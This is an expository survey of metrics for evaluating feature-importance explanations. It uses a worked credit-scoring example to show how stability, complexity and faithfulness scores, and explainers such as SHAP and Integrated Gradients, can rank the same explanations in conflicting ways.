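# Evaluating feature-importance explanations: how metrics are chosen, justified and limited, and why new ones are needed

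## What feature-importance explanations are and why they are hard to grade

A feature-importance explanation gives each input of a machine-learning model a number that measures how much that input mattered to the model's output. Researchers call each input a feature, whether it is a pixel, a word or an applicant's number of late payments. The model can be anything from a short formula for credit risk to a neural network that labels photographs. An explainer is the method that produces the explanation, and a metric is a formula for grading the explanation or the explainer.

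In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed papers that introduced explainers at twelve large computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020, and found that feature importance was the most common form of explanation. Lenders in the United States have a legal reason to be interested in such explanations, because they must tell applicants the principal reasons for refusing them credit. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for picking those reasons with an explainer.

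Most explainers produce local explanations, which account for a single prediction, such as the refusal of one loan. A global explanation describes the model as a whole. A feature that matters little across all of a lender's customers may still have decided one customer's case. An applicant who asks why the bank refused her wants the local explanation.

### A small credit model

Suppose a lender's model uses four yes-or-no features: a short credit history (H), high use of existing credit (U), a past delinquency (D) and recent credit inquiries (Q). Each is 1 if the problem is present and 0 if it is not. The model's output is the log-odds of default, that is, the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, so a higher score is worse for the applicant:

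$$s = 4HU + 3D + 2.5Q$$

The applicant has all four problems, so her score is 9.5. When an explainer removes a feature, it replaces the feature's value with the one in a reference input called the baseline. Here the baseline is a record with none of the problems, and its score is 0. (Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance of default, so a real lender's formula would include a constant, but the constant cancels out of every difference between two scores.) The effect sizes come from Shanklin and colleagues. In their example, a short history and high credit use raise the log-odds by 4 only when they occur together, and two other problems independently add 3 and 2.5. Their paper doesn't give the model as a formula or include most of the arithmetic below.

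Delinquency and inquiries account for 3 and 2.5 of the 9.5, because they add those amounts whatever else is in the file. The remaining 4 is hard to divide between H and U because it requires both.

One way to divide it is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out what a group of players earns jointly. We switch the features from their baseline values to the applicant's values one at a time and record how much the score rises at each switch. We then average each feature's rise over all 24 possible orders. In half of the orders, H comes before U, so H adds nothing and U adds 4. The reverse happens in the other half, so each averages 2. We call the resulting list explanation A.

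A more direct approach starts from the applicant and resets one feature at a time to its baseline value. Resetting H alone breaks the combination, and the score falls from 9.5 to 5.5, a drop of 4. Resetting U alone has the same effect. We call the resulting list explanation B.

| Feature | Explanation A (Shapley values) | Explanation B (drop when removed alone) |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history (H) | 2 | 4 |
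| High credit use (U) | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency (D) | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries (Q) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Sum | 9.5 | 13.5 |

The values in Explanation A add up to exactly the gap between the applicant's score and the baseline's. This property is called completeness, and *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) says that any reasonable explainer should satisfy it, at least approximately. Explanation B overshoots the gap by 4 because it counts the joint effect twice, once for H and once for U.

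B isn't necessarily wrong, though, because each of its numbers is the amount the score falls when that feature alone is reset. Clearing up the high credit use, for example, lowers the score by 4. The 2s in A can't be read this way, since no way of resetting the features, alone or together, lowers the score by 2. But removing features one at a time can also give odd results, as Shanklin and colleagues point out. If the model instead applied the penalty of 4 when *either* H or U is present, resetting one of them alone would change nothing, and both would get an importance of 0 although the penalty is real. The Shapley values would still be 2 and 2, so someone who sees only those values cannot tell whether the applicant would have to fix one of these problems or both.

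### How explainers get their numbers

The gradient, the simplest explainer in wide use, is the slope of the output with respect to each feature at a given input. It measures how fast the output would rise if the feature rose slightly. If the four switches in the credit model can slide between 0 and 1, the slope in H is 4U, which is 4 for this applicant, and the full list of slopes is 4, 4, 3, 2.5, the same as explanation B. They match because the formula is linear in each feature taken separately. In general, a slope measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, not how much of the output the feature contributes. Koenen and Wright show the difference on simulated data in which the outcome is $X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4$ plus noise. The gradient assigns $X_1$ an importance of about 1 in every case, whether $X_1$ is large, small or negative.

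Integrated Gradients computes the gradient at many points along a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages those slopes, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has travelled. For a feature $x_i$ with baseline value $x'_i$, its importance is

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

U rises from 0 to 1 along the line from the clean record to the applicant, so the slope 4U averages 2. This gives explanation A, which satisfies completeness by construction.

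LIME treats the model as a black box. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on them, and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the importances. For the credit model, the explanation depends on how far the copies stray from the original, which is controlled by a setting that many users never change. If each feature keeps the applicant's value with probability $p$, independently of the rest, the best-fitting linear model has a coefficient of $4p$ for H and for U, while D and Q stay at 3 and 2.5. This gives explanation A when $p = 1/2$ and approaches explanation B as $p$ approaches 1.

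SHAP estimates Shapley values. Calculating them exactly requires the model's output for every combination of present and absent features, or 16 outputs for four features and over a million for twenty. KernelSHAP, a common version, therefore samples combinations and estimates the values with a weighted linear regression. With the clean record as the baseline, it gives explanation A. Many implementations use a set of reference inputs instead of a single baseline, and the importances then add up to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its average output over the reference set.

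All four explainers require someone to make choices before the calculation starts. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that no explainer is free of assumptions. They list the choices that differ: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference to compare the input with, and which path or neighbourhood to use. The choice of baseline alone can make a feature seem irrelevant. In the simulation by Koenen and Wright, $X_2$ has an average value of 2. Integrated Gradients credits it with about 2 on average when the baseline is zero, but the typical credit is about 0 when the baseline is each feature's mean.

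### Disagreement on real data

Explainers also conflict on ordinary data, not just on a four-feature formula whose built-in interaction makes conflict easy to find. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compares four explainers on one prediction of a neural network, which had classed a patient as diabetic. SHAP gave blood glucose the largest importance, in favour of the diagnosis, and counted body-mass index against it. Integrated Gradients also counted glucose in favour, but it counted body-mass index in favour too, and blood pressure against.

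Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies to learn how often explainers disagree. Of these, 22 almost always used several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. All but one thought the raw numbers from different explainers were not comparable. They judged disagreement by which features came out on top, in what order, and whether each pushed the prediction up or down.

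The researchers turned those concerns into measurements. One measure, feature agreement, is the fraction of the top $k$ features that two explanations share. In the credit example with $k = 2$, it is zero, because A ranks delinquency and inquiries highest, while B ranks the short history and the high credit use highest. A notice that gave two principal reasons based on A would therefore share neither with a notice based on B. The rank correlation between A and B, which runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order, is −0.78.

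Krishna and colleagues then compared six explainers on four datasets of tables, text and images. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with seven features each, 14 of the 15 pairs of explainers had a negative rank correlation on several defendants. On news articles, where each word is a feature, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words at the same rank. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP, which work on patches of the picture, agreed closely, with a rank correlation of about 0.90. But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input), compared pixel by pixel, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

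On the tabular data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with the gradient multiplied by the input, but agreement between the two pairs was poor. This fits Koenen and Wright's argument that explainers conflict mainly because they measure different quantities, sensitivity in the first pair and contribution in the second, and only secondarily because some are better than others. But this probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Krishna and colleagues found disagreement at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, a much simpler model. They suggest that complicated models are harder to approximate, so explainers may each go wrong in a different way. A user cannot tell from the size of a disagreement whether two explainers are measuring different things, in which case both can be right, or making different errors,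 in which case at least one is wrong.

Practitioners have no standard way to choose between explanations that disagree. In a second study, the same group showed 25 people, some of them from the interviews, pairs of COMPAS explanations chosen because they disagreed strongly, and asked which they would rely on. The most common reasons for a choice were the theory behind a method or how recent its paper was (33%) and a match with the participant's own intuition (32%). Participants chose KernelSHAP in two thirds of the pairs that included it, and gradient times input in 7% of the pairs that included that method. Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Of these, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear method, and two would use a metric, although metrics also disagree with one another.

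### Why nobody has an answer key

Grading a classifier is easy because somebody has labelled the test photographs. Explanations have no such labels, and as Rawal and colleagues note, real applications have no oracle that could supply them. The usual reason given is that the model is opaque, since people who knew which features it relied on would not need an explainer. Opacity is only part of the difficulty, because A and B differ even though nothing about the credit model is hidden. Choosing between them requires deciding what "mattered" should mean, and Sarpong and Commey say that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed. Some explanations can still be ruled out without a unique right answer. For example, one that gave delinquency an importance of 0 would be wrong on either reading.

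A metric can compare an explanation with human annotations, for example by checking whether it highlights the region of a scan that a radiologist outlined as suspicious. Covert and Lee (2022) explain in their lecture slides, *Evaluating XAI*, that such a comparison tests the model and the explanation together. If a classifier has learned to recognise an animal by the background of the photograph, an explanation that correctly highlights the background will score badly against a human outline of the animal, even though the fault lies with the model. Human annotations also penalise a model for using a legitimate signal that experts have not noticed yet.

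Judging an explanation by eye can be misleading. Nauta and colleagues cite a well-known case in which heatmaps for image classifiers looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any information about the classifier. Because the outlines fall on the object, the heatmap looks sensible, and a viewer can easily mistake it for an account of the model's reasoning.

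Despite this, for years it was normal to evaluate a new explainer by looking at examples. Of the 312 papers in the review that introduced an explainer, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few explanations that seemed reasonable and were possibly hand-picked. A quantitative evaluation appeared in 58% of the papers and a user study in 22%. Only 23% of the papers with user studies, or about one paper in twenty overall, involved experts in the field of application. The reviewers did not read appendices, so they may have missed some tests, and the share of purely anecdotal papers was falling by 2020. Among the papers that measured something, 73 measured only one property, often agreement with what people already believed.

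## Deciding which properties an explanation should have

Without a known correct explanation to compare against, researchers must first decide what makes an explanation good, and they usually do this by listing properties it should have. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) lists three: an explanation should represent the model accurately (faithfulness), change little when the input changes slightly (stability, measured by its opposite, sensitivity), and concentrate on few features (low complexity).

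Nauta and colleagues collected twelve properties from the conceptual literature. Six concern the content of an explanation: correctness, completeness (how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers, not whether its numbers add up), consistency for identical inputs, continuity across similar inputs, contrastivity (whether it explains why this outcome occurred rather than another), and whether people can make sense of the features it uses. Three concern its presentation: compactness, format and a measure of confidence. The last three concern the user: relevance to their needs, coherence with their prior beliefs, and their ability to influence the explanation.

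In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) started from formulas instead of concepts and found that nearly all the formulas measure one of four properties. Three are also on Bhatt and colleagues' list. The fourth, homogeneity, is whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people, for example whether a lender's explanations are as accurate for women as for men.

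| Property | Bhatt and colleagues | Nauta and colleagues | Subhash and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | high faithfulness | correctness | faithfulness |
| Stability | low sensitivity | continuity | robustness |
| Low complexity | low complexity | compactness | complexity |
| Plausibility | not included | coherence | not included |

The lists' agreement in the first three rows is weaker support than it looks, because Subhash and colleagues took several of their formulas from Bhatt and colleagues.

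### What speaks for each property

Some authors justify a property as an axiom, a requirement that any acceptable explainer must meet. Two such axioms are completeness in the adding-up sense and implementation invariance, which requires the same explanation for any two models that give the same output on every input. Axioms are exact, but an axiom is persuasive only to people who want what it requires. Explanation B breaks completeness, for example, which counts against it only for a reader who wants to divide up the total score.

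Bhatt and colleagues look to the philosophy of science for the properties an explanation should have. For stability, they cite Lipton's view that an explanation should vary in proportion to changes in the system it explains. For faithfulness they cite Ruben on relevance, and for low complexity Batterman and Rice, who argue for minimal explanations that keep only the relevant features. Lipton's principle only partly supports their case for stability. It rules out explanations that change sharply while the model's output stays the same, as well as those that stay the same while the output changes sharply, but a sensitivity score detects only the first problem.

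A third reason to choose a property is that users need it. Subhash and colleagues argue that people assume an explanation also holds for cases that look similar, and will act wrongly if it doesn't. People who trust an unfaithful explanation draw false conclusions about the model. User studies have found that explanations become less useful as they take more effort to read.

These grounds vary with the user. An applicant who wants to know what to change before reapplying needs a short list of changes that all work. A scientist searching a model of protein interactions for new leads may accept a long list, because she can weed out false leads but cannot recover ones the explanation omits. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, organise their analysis around the user's reason for wanting an explanation,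 which they argue determines how much each property matters. They distinguish three reasons: to check the model for some other quality such as fairness, to justify decisions to colleagues and patients, and to learn something new. They concede that the benefits of explanations still need proof in practice, so this ground can be tested but mostly has not been.

### Measuring stability

Bhatt and colleagues begin with a neighbourhood. For an input $x$, it contains the data points $z$ that lie within a distance $r$ of $x$ and for which the model gives the same output:

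$$\mathcal{N}_r = \{z : \rho(x,z) \le r,\ f(x) = f(z)\}.$$

They then measure how far the explanation $g(z)$ lies from $g(x)$, using a distance $D$. Maximum sensitivity is the largest such distance, and average sensitivity weights the distances by a probability distribution $P_x$ centred on $x$:

$$\mu_{\max} = \max_{z \in \mathcal{N}_r} D\big(g(x), g(z)\big), \qquad \mu_{\text{avg}} = \int_{\mathcal{N}_r} D\big(g(x), g(z)\big)\,P_x(z)\,dz .$$

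Our applicant's neighbours here are the four applicants who each have one problem fewer. Their scores are 5.5, 5.5, 6.5 and 7, so if the lender refuses everyone who scores above 5, it refuses them all. If the missing problem is the delinquency or the inquiries, only that feature's importance changes under both methods, by 3 or 2.5 respectively. If it is the short history or the high credit use, the joint penalty disappears, so the importances of H and U both fall to 0. The straight-line distance of this change is 2.83 for the method behind A and 5.66 for the method behind B. The maximum sensitivity is 3 for A and 5.66 for B, and the average over the four neighbours is 2.79 for A and 4.20 for B.

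A looks better on both formulas, but neither explainer has made a mistake. An applicant with only one of the two problems doesn't incur the joint penalty, so an explanation that kept H and U at their old values would be false. Part of A's advantage also comes from scale, since its numbers are smaller. If we divide each maximum by the length of the original explanation, the figures become 0.62 and 0.82. Subhash and colleagues describe a relative version of the measure that others designed to account for scale.

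Because of the condition $f(x) = f(z)$, sensitivity also depends on what we take as the output. We have used the decision to refuse. If we used the score instead, the applicant would have no neighbours except herself, because no other combination of problems gives 9.5, and every explainer would get a sensitivity of 0. Subhash and colleagues' general formula drops the condition, so it also counts changes in the explanation that follow real changes in the output.

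The choice between maximum and average depends on what the evaluator is worried about. The average is easy to estimate by sampling, while a single odd neighbour can determine the maximum. But someone worried about manipulation needs the maximum because it measures the worst case. Subhash and colleagues cite work on image classifiers in which an attacker makes an invisible change to a medical scan that shifts the explanation away from the tumour without changing the diagnosis.

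### Measuring complexity

For complexity, Bhatt and colleagues convert the importances into shares of the total, ignoring their signs, and compute the entropy of those shares:

$$p_i = \frac{|g_i|}{\sum_j |g_j|}, \qquad \mu_C = -\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \ln p_i .$$

Entropy is 0 when one feature has all the importance and reaches its maximum, $\ln d$, when all $d$ features have equal shares. For four features the maximum is 1.386 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). Explanation A has an entropy of 1.371 nats and explanation B has 1.367. These values are close even though the two explanations share no top-two features, because entropy depends on how evenly the importance is spread, not on which features have it.

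Subhash and colleagues doubt whether entropy matches what people find complex. They also describe a measure by Nguyen and Martínez that counts how many of the top-ranked features must keep their values for the output to stay within a chosen tolerance. In a simple version for the credit model, we reset all the other features to the clean record. With a tolerance of 5, A needs two features, since delinquency and inquiries alone give 5.5 of the 9.5, and B needs three. With a tolerance of 3, A needs all four and B still needs three. The evaluator's choice of tolerance therefore determines which explanation is simpler.

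### Where the properties conflict

Stability and simplicity can't justify an explanation on their own. An explainer that named a short credit history as the only reason for every applicant, whatever the file or the model, would have a sensitivity and a complexity of 0. Those are the best possible scores on two of the three criteria of Bhatt and colleagues, but the explanation would contain no information about the model.

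Faithfulness can conflict with stability. Subhash and colleagues point out that if a model's behaviour changes sharply between neighbouring inputs, a faithful explanation has to change sharply too. They therefore recommend maximising stability only among explanations that are faithful enough. The two properties don't always conflict, though. Gradients often vary more erratically than the model's output, and averaging them over a small region can make an explanation both more stable and more faithful.

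*Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) combines several gradient-based explanations of an image classifier's prediction into a weighted average, choosing the weights to minimise either average sensitivity or a measure of unfaithfulness. On all five network architectures, the combination optimised for faithfulness was between 15% and 57% more sensitive than the one optimised for low sensitivity. It was still less sensitive than most of the individual explainers, so in this setting optimising for faithfulness reduced stability, but not prohibitively.

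Averaging can also make an explanation more complex. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of two explanations for a two-feature model, $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Each has a complexity of 0, but their average, $(-0.5, 0.5)$, has the highest possible complexity.

### Why plausibility is a separate matter

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing plausibility with faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes to be the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it gives her no reason to doubt it.

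They conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness. People's ratings measure plausibility, and their annotations reflect what they think the model *should* do, but an explainer must also explain the model's wrong predictions. This rule is too strict for a model that people can read, such as the credit formula, because they can rule out some explanations themselves.

Jacovi and Goldberg extend the warning to experiments that measure how well people perform a task with explanations. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve. The explanations are still unfaithful, because the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

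They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so anyone who looks hard enough will always find some input on which it is wrong. They propose judging how faithful an explanation is on particular tasks or kinds of input instead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still adopts both the distinction and the graded view.

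### The Attribution Impossibility

Another conflict appears when the lender retrains its model. In the preprint *The Attribution Impossibility*, independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) claim that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are correlated. They use all three words in special senses. Let $\varphi_j(f)$ be the global importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, for instance its average absolute SHAP value.

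- A ranking is *faithful* to $f$ if it puts $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model that training might produce.
- It is *complete* if, for every pair of features, it puts one above the other.

The argument depends on models that are about equally good but rank the features differently, which correlated features make possible. Suppose that in the lender's records a past delinquency and recent inquiries always occur together. The formula $4HU + 2.5D + 3Q$ then gives every customer on record the same score as the original $4HU + 3D + 2.5Q$, so the data offer no reason to prefer either. But SHAP ranks delinquency above inquiries for the original and below them for the alternative. Caraker and colleagues assume that such a pair of models exists for any two features in a correlated group, and call this the Rashomon property. They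 derive it from symmetry, since swapping the roles of two features that are interchangeable in the data leaves a model's expected error unchanged and swaps their importances.

A feature ranking cannot be complete, stable and faithful at once if two models disagree about which of two features matters more. Suppose model $f$ gives feature $j$ more importance than feature $k$, and model $f'$ does the reverse. A complete ranking puts one of them first, say $j$. If the ranking is stable, $j$ also comes first for $f'$. But a ranking faithful to $f'$ must put $k$ first, which is a contradiction.

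Caraker and colleagues describe two options for the lender. It can report one model's ranking and accept that retraining may reverse it, or it can train many models, average the importances, and report a tie where the averages don't reliably differ. They call the second procedure DASH. In their simulations, single-model rankings of correlated features reversed 16–19% of the time, and averaging over 25 models reduced this to 3–4%. Giving up faithfulness isn't a separate option in their analysis, because the best compromise ranking would also treat interchangeable features as tied.

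Their presentation of the result has a flaw. Under their definition, faithfulness to $f$ already requires $j$ above $k$, and faithfulness to $f'$ requires the reverse, so no single ranking can satisfy both, whether or not it is complete. A tie satisfies neither requirement. Ties avoid the conflict only under the looser standard they adopt later, which counts a ranking as unfaithful only if it puts two features in an order that contradicts the model. The three-way conflict is real under that standard, but their main definition uses a different one.

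Caraker and colleagues also use faithfulness in an unusual sense. They ask whether a ranking matches the explainer's own numbers, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg ask whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning. Explanations A and B rank the features in nearly opposite orders, yet both rankings are faithful in Caraker and colleagues' sense because each matches its own explanation's numbers. Even a ranking from an explainer that produced nonsense would pass. They also define stability across retrained models, rather than across neighbouring inputs as Bhatt and colleagues do.

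An explanation may not need to be stable in this sense, because accurate explanations of two models should differ if the models use different features. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this by distinguishing what one model learned from what models of its kind tend to learn. The refused applicant wants to know what the lender's model learned. Lasso, a regression method, often keeps one of several correlated features and drops the rest, so an average over many Lasso models could attribute her refusal to a feature that the lender's model ignores. For debugging a model in use, Caraker and colleagues recommend that model's own SHAP values, but warn about their instability.

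They checked the theorem with Lean, a program that verifies proofs mechanically, so an error in the logic is unlikely, but Lean can't check whether the definitions match what people mean by the words. The central result assumes nothing beyond the Rashomon property. Their survey of 77 public datasets, in which 68% showed unstable rankings, suggests that the problem is common in practice. Their more detailed numerical claims deserve less confidence. When two features have a correlation of 0.9, their idealised formula for boosted decision trees predicts that one will receive about 5.3 times the importance of the other, but the ratios they measured at tree depths of up to six were between 1.3 and 2.0. Two of their tables also conflict. For the same correlation and a difference of 0.2 between the features' true effects, rankings reverse 48% of the time in one table and never in the other.

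### Which properties are necessary

Faithfulness is the property with the strongest case for being required, because people who use an explanation to understand the model need it to be accurate. Even so, the system that highlights punctuation marks would help users who only want to know when to distrust a prediction.

It is less settled whether stability is part of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only when its reasoning is similar. If so, an explanation that changes between similar inputs while the decision stays the same is unfaithful, and stability is part of faithfulness. They don't endorse this assumption, and the credit model violates it. The lender refuses the applicant with or without her short history, but the joint penalty contributes only when her history is short. Markus and colleagues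 instead treat similar explanations for similar cases as part of what makes an explanation understandable. On that view, stability would help the reader but would not be evidence that the explanation is accurate.

Low complexity seems more like a convenience than a requirement, because a lender can compute a full explanation and print only the two largest reasons. Nauta and colleagues also class compactness as a matter of presentation. But an applicant who needs to act on the lender's notice may find a long list as unhelpful as no list.

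Nobody has a principled way to weigh the properties against each other. Decker and colleagues' method can optimise several metrics at once, but the user has to supply a weight for each. In the credit example, A has the lower sensitivity and B has the lower complexity, by 0.004 nats. Sensitivity here is in log-odds, so combining the two into one grade would require a conversion rate between log-odds and nats, which none of the lists provides.

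## Turning faithfulness into a formula

A faithful explanation represents the model accurately, so a faithfulness metric has to compare the explanation with the model's behavior. The metrics below all alter the input, run the model again and check whether the output responds as the explanation implies. They are based on different interpretations of what an explanation implies, and in the credit example this difference alone makes A score better on some metrics and B on others.

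For a set of features $S$, let $x^{\setminus S}$ be the applicant's record with the features in $S$ reset to the baseline, and let $x^{S}$ be the record that keeps only the features in $S$ and resets the rest. The score $s$ is still the log-odds of default. (Images and text have no clean record to reset to, so evaluators must also decide what replaces a removed feature.)

### Removing the top features, or keeping only those

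In 2020 DeYoung and colleagues proposed two metrics for models that classify text. Both grade a rationale $R$, a set of features named as important without any numbers:

$$\text{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R}).$$

Comprehensiveness measures how much the score drops after removing the features named in the rationale. If the prediction depends on those features, the drop should be large, so higher is better. Sufficiency measures how much the score drops after keeping only those features. If they are enough to support the prediction, the drop should be small, so lower is better.

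To grade a numerical explanation, an evaluator takes its top $k$ features as the rationale. With $k = 1$, explanation A's rationale is the delinquency, and resetting it lowers the score by 3. Explanation B has a tie for first between the short history and the high credit use, and resetting either lowers the score by 4, so B does better on comprehensiveness. The delinquency alone gives a score of 3, while a short history alone gives 0, because the joint penalty needs both problems. A therefore does better on sufficiency, where lower values are better, with 6.5 against 9.5 for B.

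Both results describe the model correctly. The penalty of 4 requires the short history, but the short history alone produces none of it.

The verdict also depends on $k$:

| Top features used | Score drop when removed, A | Score drop when removed, B | Score when only these are kept, A | Score when only these are kept, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
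| 4 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The drops are the comprehensiveness values, and subtracting each value in the last two columns from 9.5 gives sufficiency. With two features, A scores better on both metrics. With three, A scores better on comprehensiveness and B on sufficiency, the reverse of the result for one feature.

DeYoung and colleagues used the probability of the predicted class instead of log-odds. This choice can't change which explanation scores better in a single comparison, because higher log-odds always mean a higher probability, but it can change the result when a metric averages or squares several changes.

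### Working through the whole ranking

One way to avoid picking a single $k$ is to average over many. Samek and colleagues did this for images in 2017 with the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). They replaced image regions with random pixels, starting with the region the explanation ranked highest, and averaged the drop in the class score over the steps. If $S_k$ is the set of the top $k$ features and removal means resetting to the baseline, the formula for $L$ steps is

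$$\text{AOPC}_L = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S_k})\big].$$

AOPC tests an explanation's ranking of features. If the ranking is right, removing features in that order should lower the score quickly. Over all four features, AOPC is 5.5 for A and 4.9 for B. B does worse because it ranks the short history and the high credit use at the top. Removing the first of these cancels their whole joint penalty, so removing the second doesn't change the score. A ranks the same pair last, so the removal that has no effect comes at the end.

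Petsiuk and colleagues (2018) used two curves. The deletion curve shows the score as they remove the top-ranked pixels, so a small area under it is good. For the insertion curve, they start with a blurred copy of the image and restore pixels in order of importance. A large area under this curve supports the claim that the highest-ranked features restore the prediction fastest. If we add the applicant's problems back to a clean record and scale the horizontal axis to run from 0 to 1, the insertion area is 4.69 for A and 3.94 for B. A also does better on deletion, with an area of 3.81 against 4.56 for B.

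Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, a software toolkit for comparing explainers on tabular data, use noise instead of complete removal. Their prediction gap on important features (PGI) adds random noise to the top $k$ features and takes the average size of the change in the output, in either direction:

$$\text{PGI}_k = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|s(x) - s(x')|\,\big], \quad \text{where } x' \text{ is } x \text{ with noise in } S_k .$$

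The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) does the same for all the other features. If the top features matter and the rest don't, as the explanation implies, PGI should be high and PGU low. The reported values combine the results for several values of $k$.

Gaussian noise makes little sense for yes-or-no features, so suppose the noise resets each chosen feature with probability one half. Averaged over $k = 1$ to 4, PGI is 3.69 for A and 3.81 for B, and PGU is 2.31 for A and 2.19 for B. B scores better on both, although A scored better on AOPC. Resetting either half of the joint penalty cancels it, so naming both halves is an advantage under partial removal. The noise cancels the pair's 4 points three times in four, but the delinquency's 3 points only half the time.

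PGI also depends on the width of the noise. Rawal and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 when $X_1 > 0$ and ignores $X_2$, at the point (2, 2). An explanation that ranks $X_1$ first is plainly better than one that ranks $X_2$ first. The worse explanation has a PGI of 0, since changing $X_2$ does nothing. But the better one also has a PGI close to 0 unless the noise is wide enough to move $X_1$ from 2 to below 0. With Gaussian noise, that happens about three times in 100,000 when the standard deviation is 0.5, and about 16% of the time when it is 2. Rawal and colleagues found PGI unstable even with wide noise.

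### Checking the numbers as well as the order

Every metric so far uses only the order of the features. An explanation that assigned the four features importances of 400, 300, 200 and 100 would score the same as any other with the same ranking.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, take the numbers literally, as a prediction of how much the output will change. They draw a random perturbation $I$, subtract it from the input, and compare the change that the explanation $g$ predicts with the change that occurs:

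$$\text{INFD}(g) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top} g - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\big)^2\Big].$$

Lower infidelity is better. In the credit model, resetting a feature subtracts 1 from it, so $I^{\top}g$ is the sum of the reset features' importances. For features on other scales, $g$ has to hold the change in output per unit of each feature, so if an explainer reports total contributions, they have to be converted first.

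Suppose each perturbation resets one feature, chosen at random. B's scores are the drops from exactly these resets, so its infidelity is 0. A is wrong by 2 on both the short history and the high credit use, so its infidelity is $(4 + 4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 2$. Now suppose the only perturbation resets everything at once. The true drop is 9.5, which A predicts exactly, while B predicts 13.5, for an infidelity of $4^2 = 16$, so the same formula now ranks A above B.

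Bhatt and colleagues use a looser test. Their faithfulness correlation asks only that the summed importances of a set of features rise and fall with the drop in output when that set is reset:

$$\mu_F = \operatorname*{corr}_{S:\,|S| = n}\Big(\sum_{i \in S} g_i,\; s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S})\Big).$$

The evaluator fixes the set size $n$, so adding 100 to every importance raises all the sums by the same amount and leaves the correlation unchanged. Doubling every importance also leaves it unchanged. The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

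| Features reset together | Infidelity, A | Infidelity, B | Faithfulness correlation, A | Faithfulness correlation, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | −0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0.45 | −0.34 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 0.95 | −0.92 |
| 4 | 0 | 16 | undefined | undefined |

With one feature at a time, B has a perfect correlation and A has a strongly negative one. With three at a time, their positions are nearly reversed.

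Yeh and colleagues prove several results that explain such reversals. If each perturbation removes one feature, the explanation with the lowest infidelity is the list of individual drops (B). If those perturbations shrink towards zero, the best explanation approaches the gradient. If the perturbations remove sets of features with a particular weighting by size, the Shapley values (A) are best. If the only perturbation is the full step to the baseline, every explanation that satisfies completeness is equally good, including one that attributes all 9.5 points in the credit model to recent inquiries.

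Yeh and colleagues present this as a strength, because one formula covers many explainers and can generate new ones. But it also makes the formula less useful for comparing explainers neutrally, since the choice of perturbations nearly determines which explainer scores best.

### Three choices inside each metric

Shanklin and colleagues define this kind of conflict. Two metrics $F$ and $F'$ are *rank-non-equivalent* if, for some model score and input, there are explanations $e$ and $e'$ such that $F$ rates $e$ as more faithful than $e'$ and $F'$ rates $e'$ as more faithful than $e$. Top-1 comprehensiveness and top-1 sufficiency are rank-non-equivalent because they rank A and B in opposite orders.

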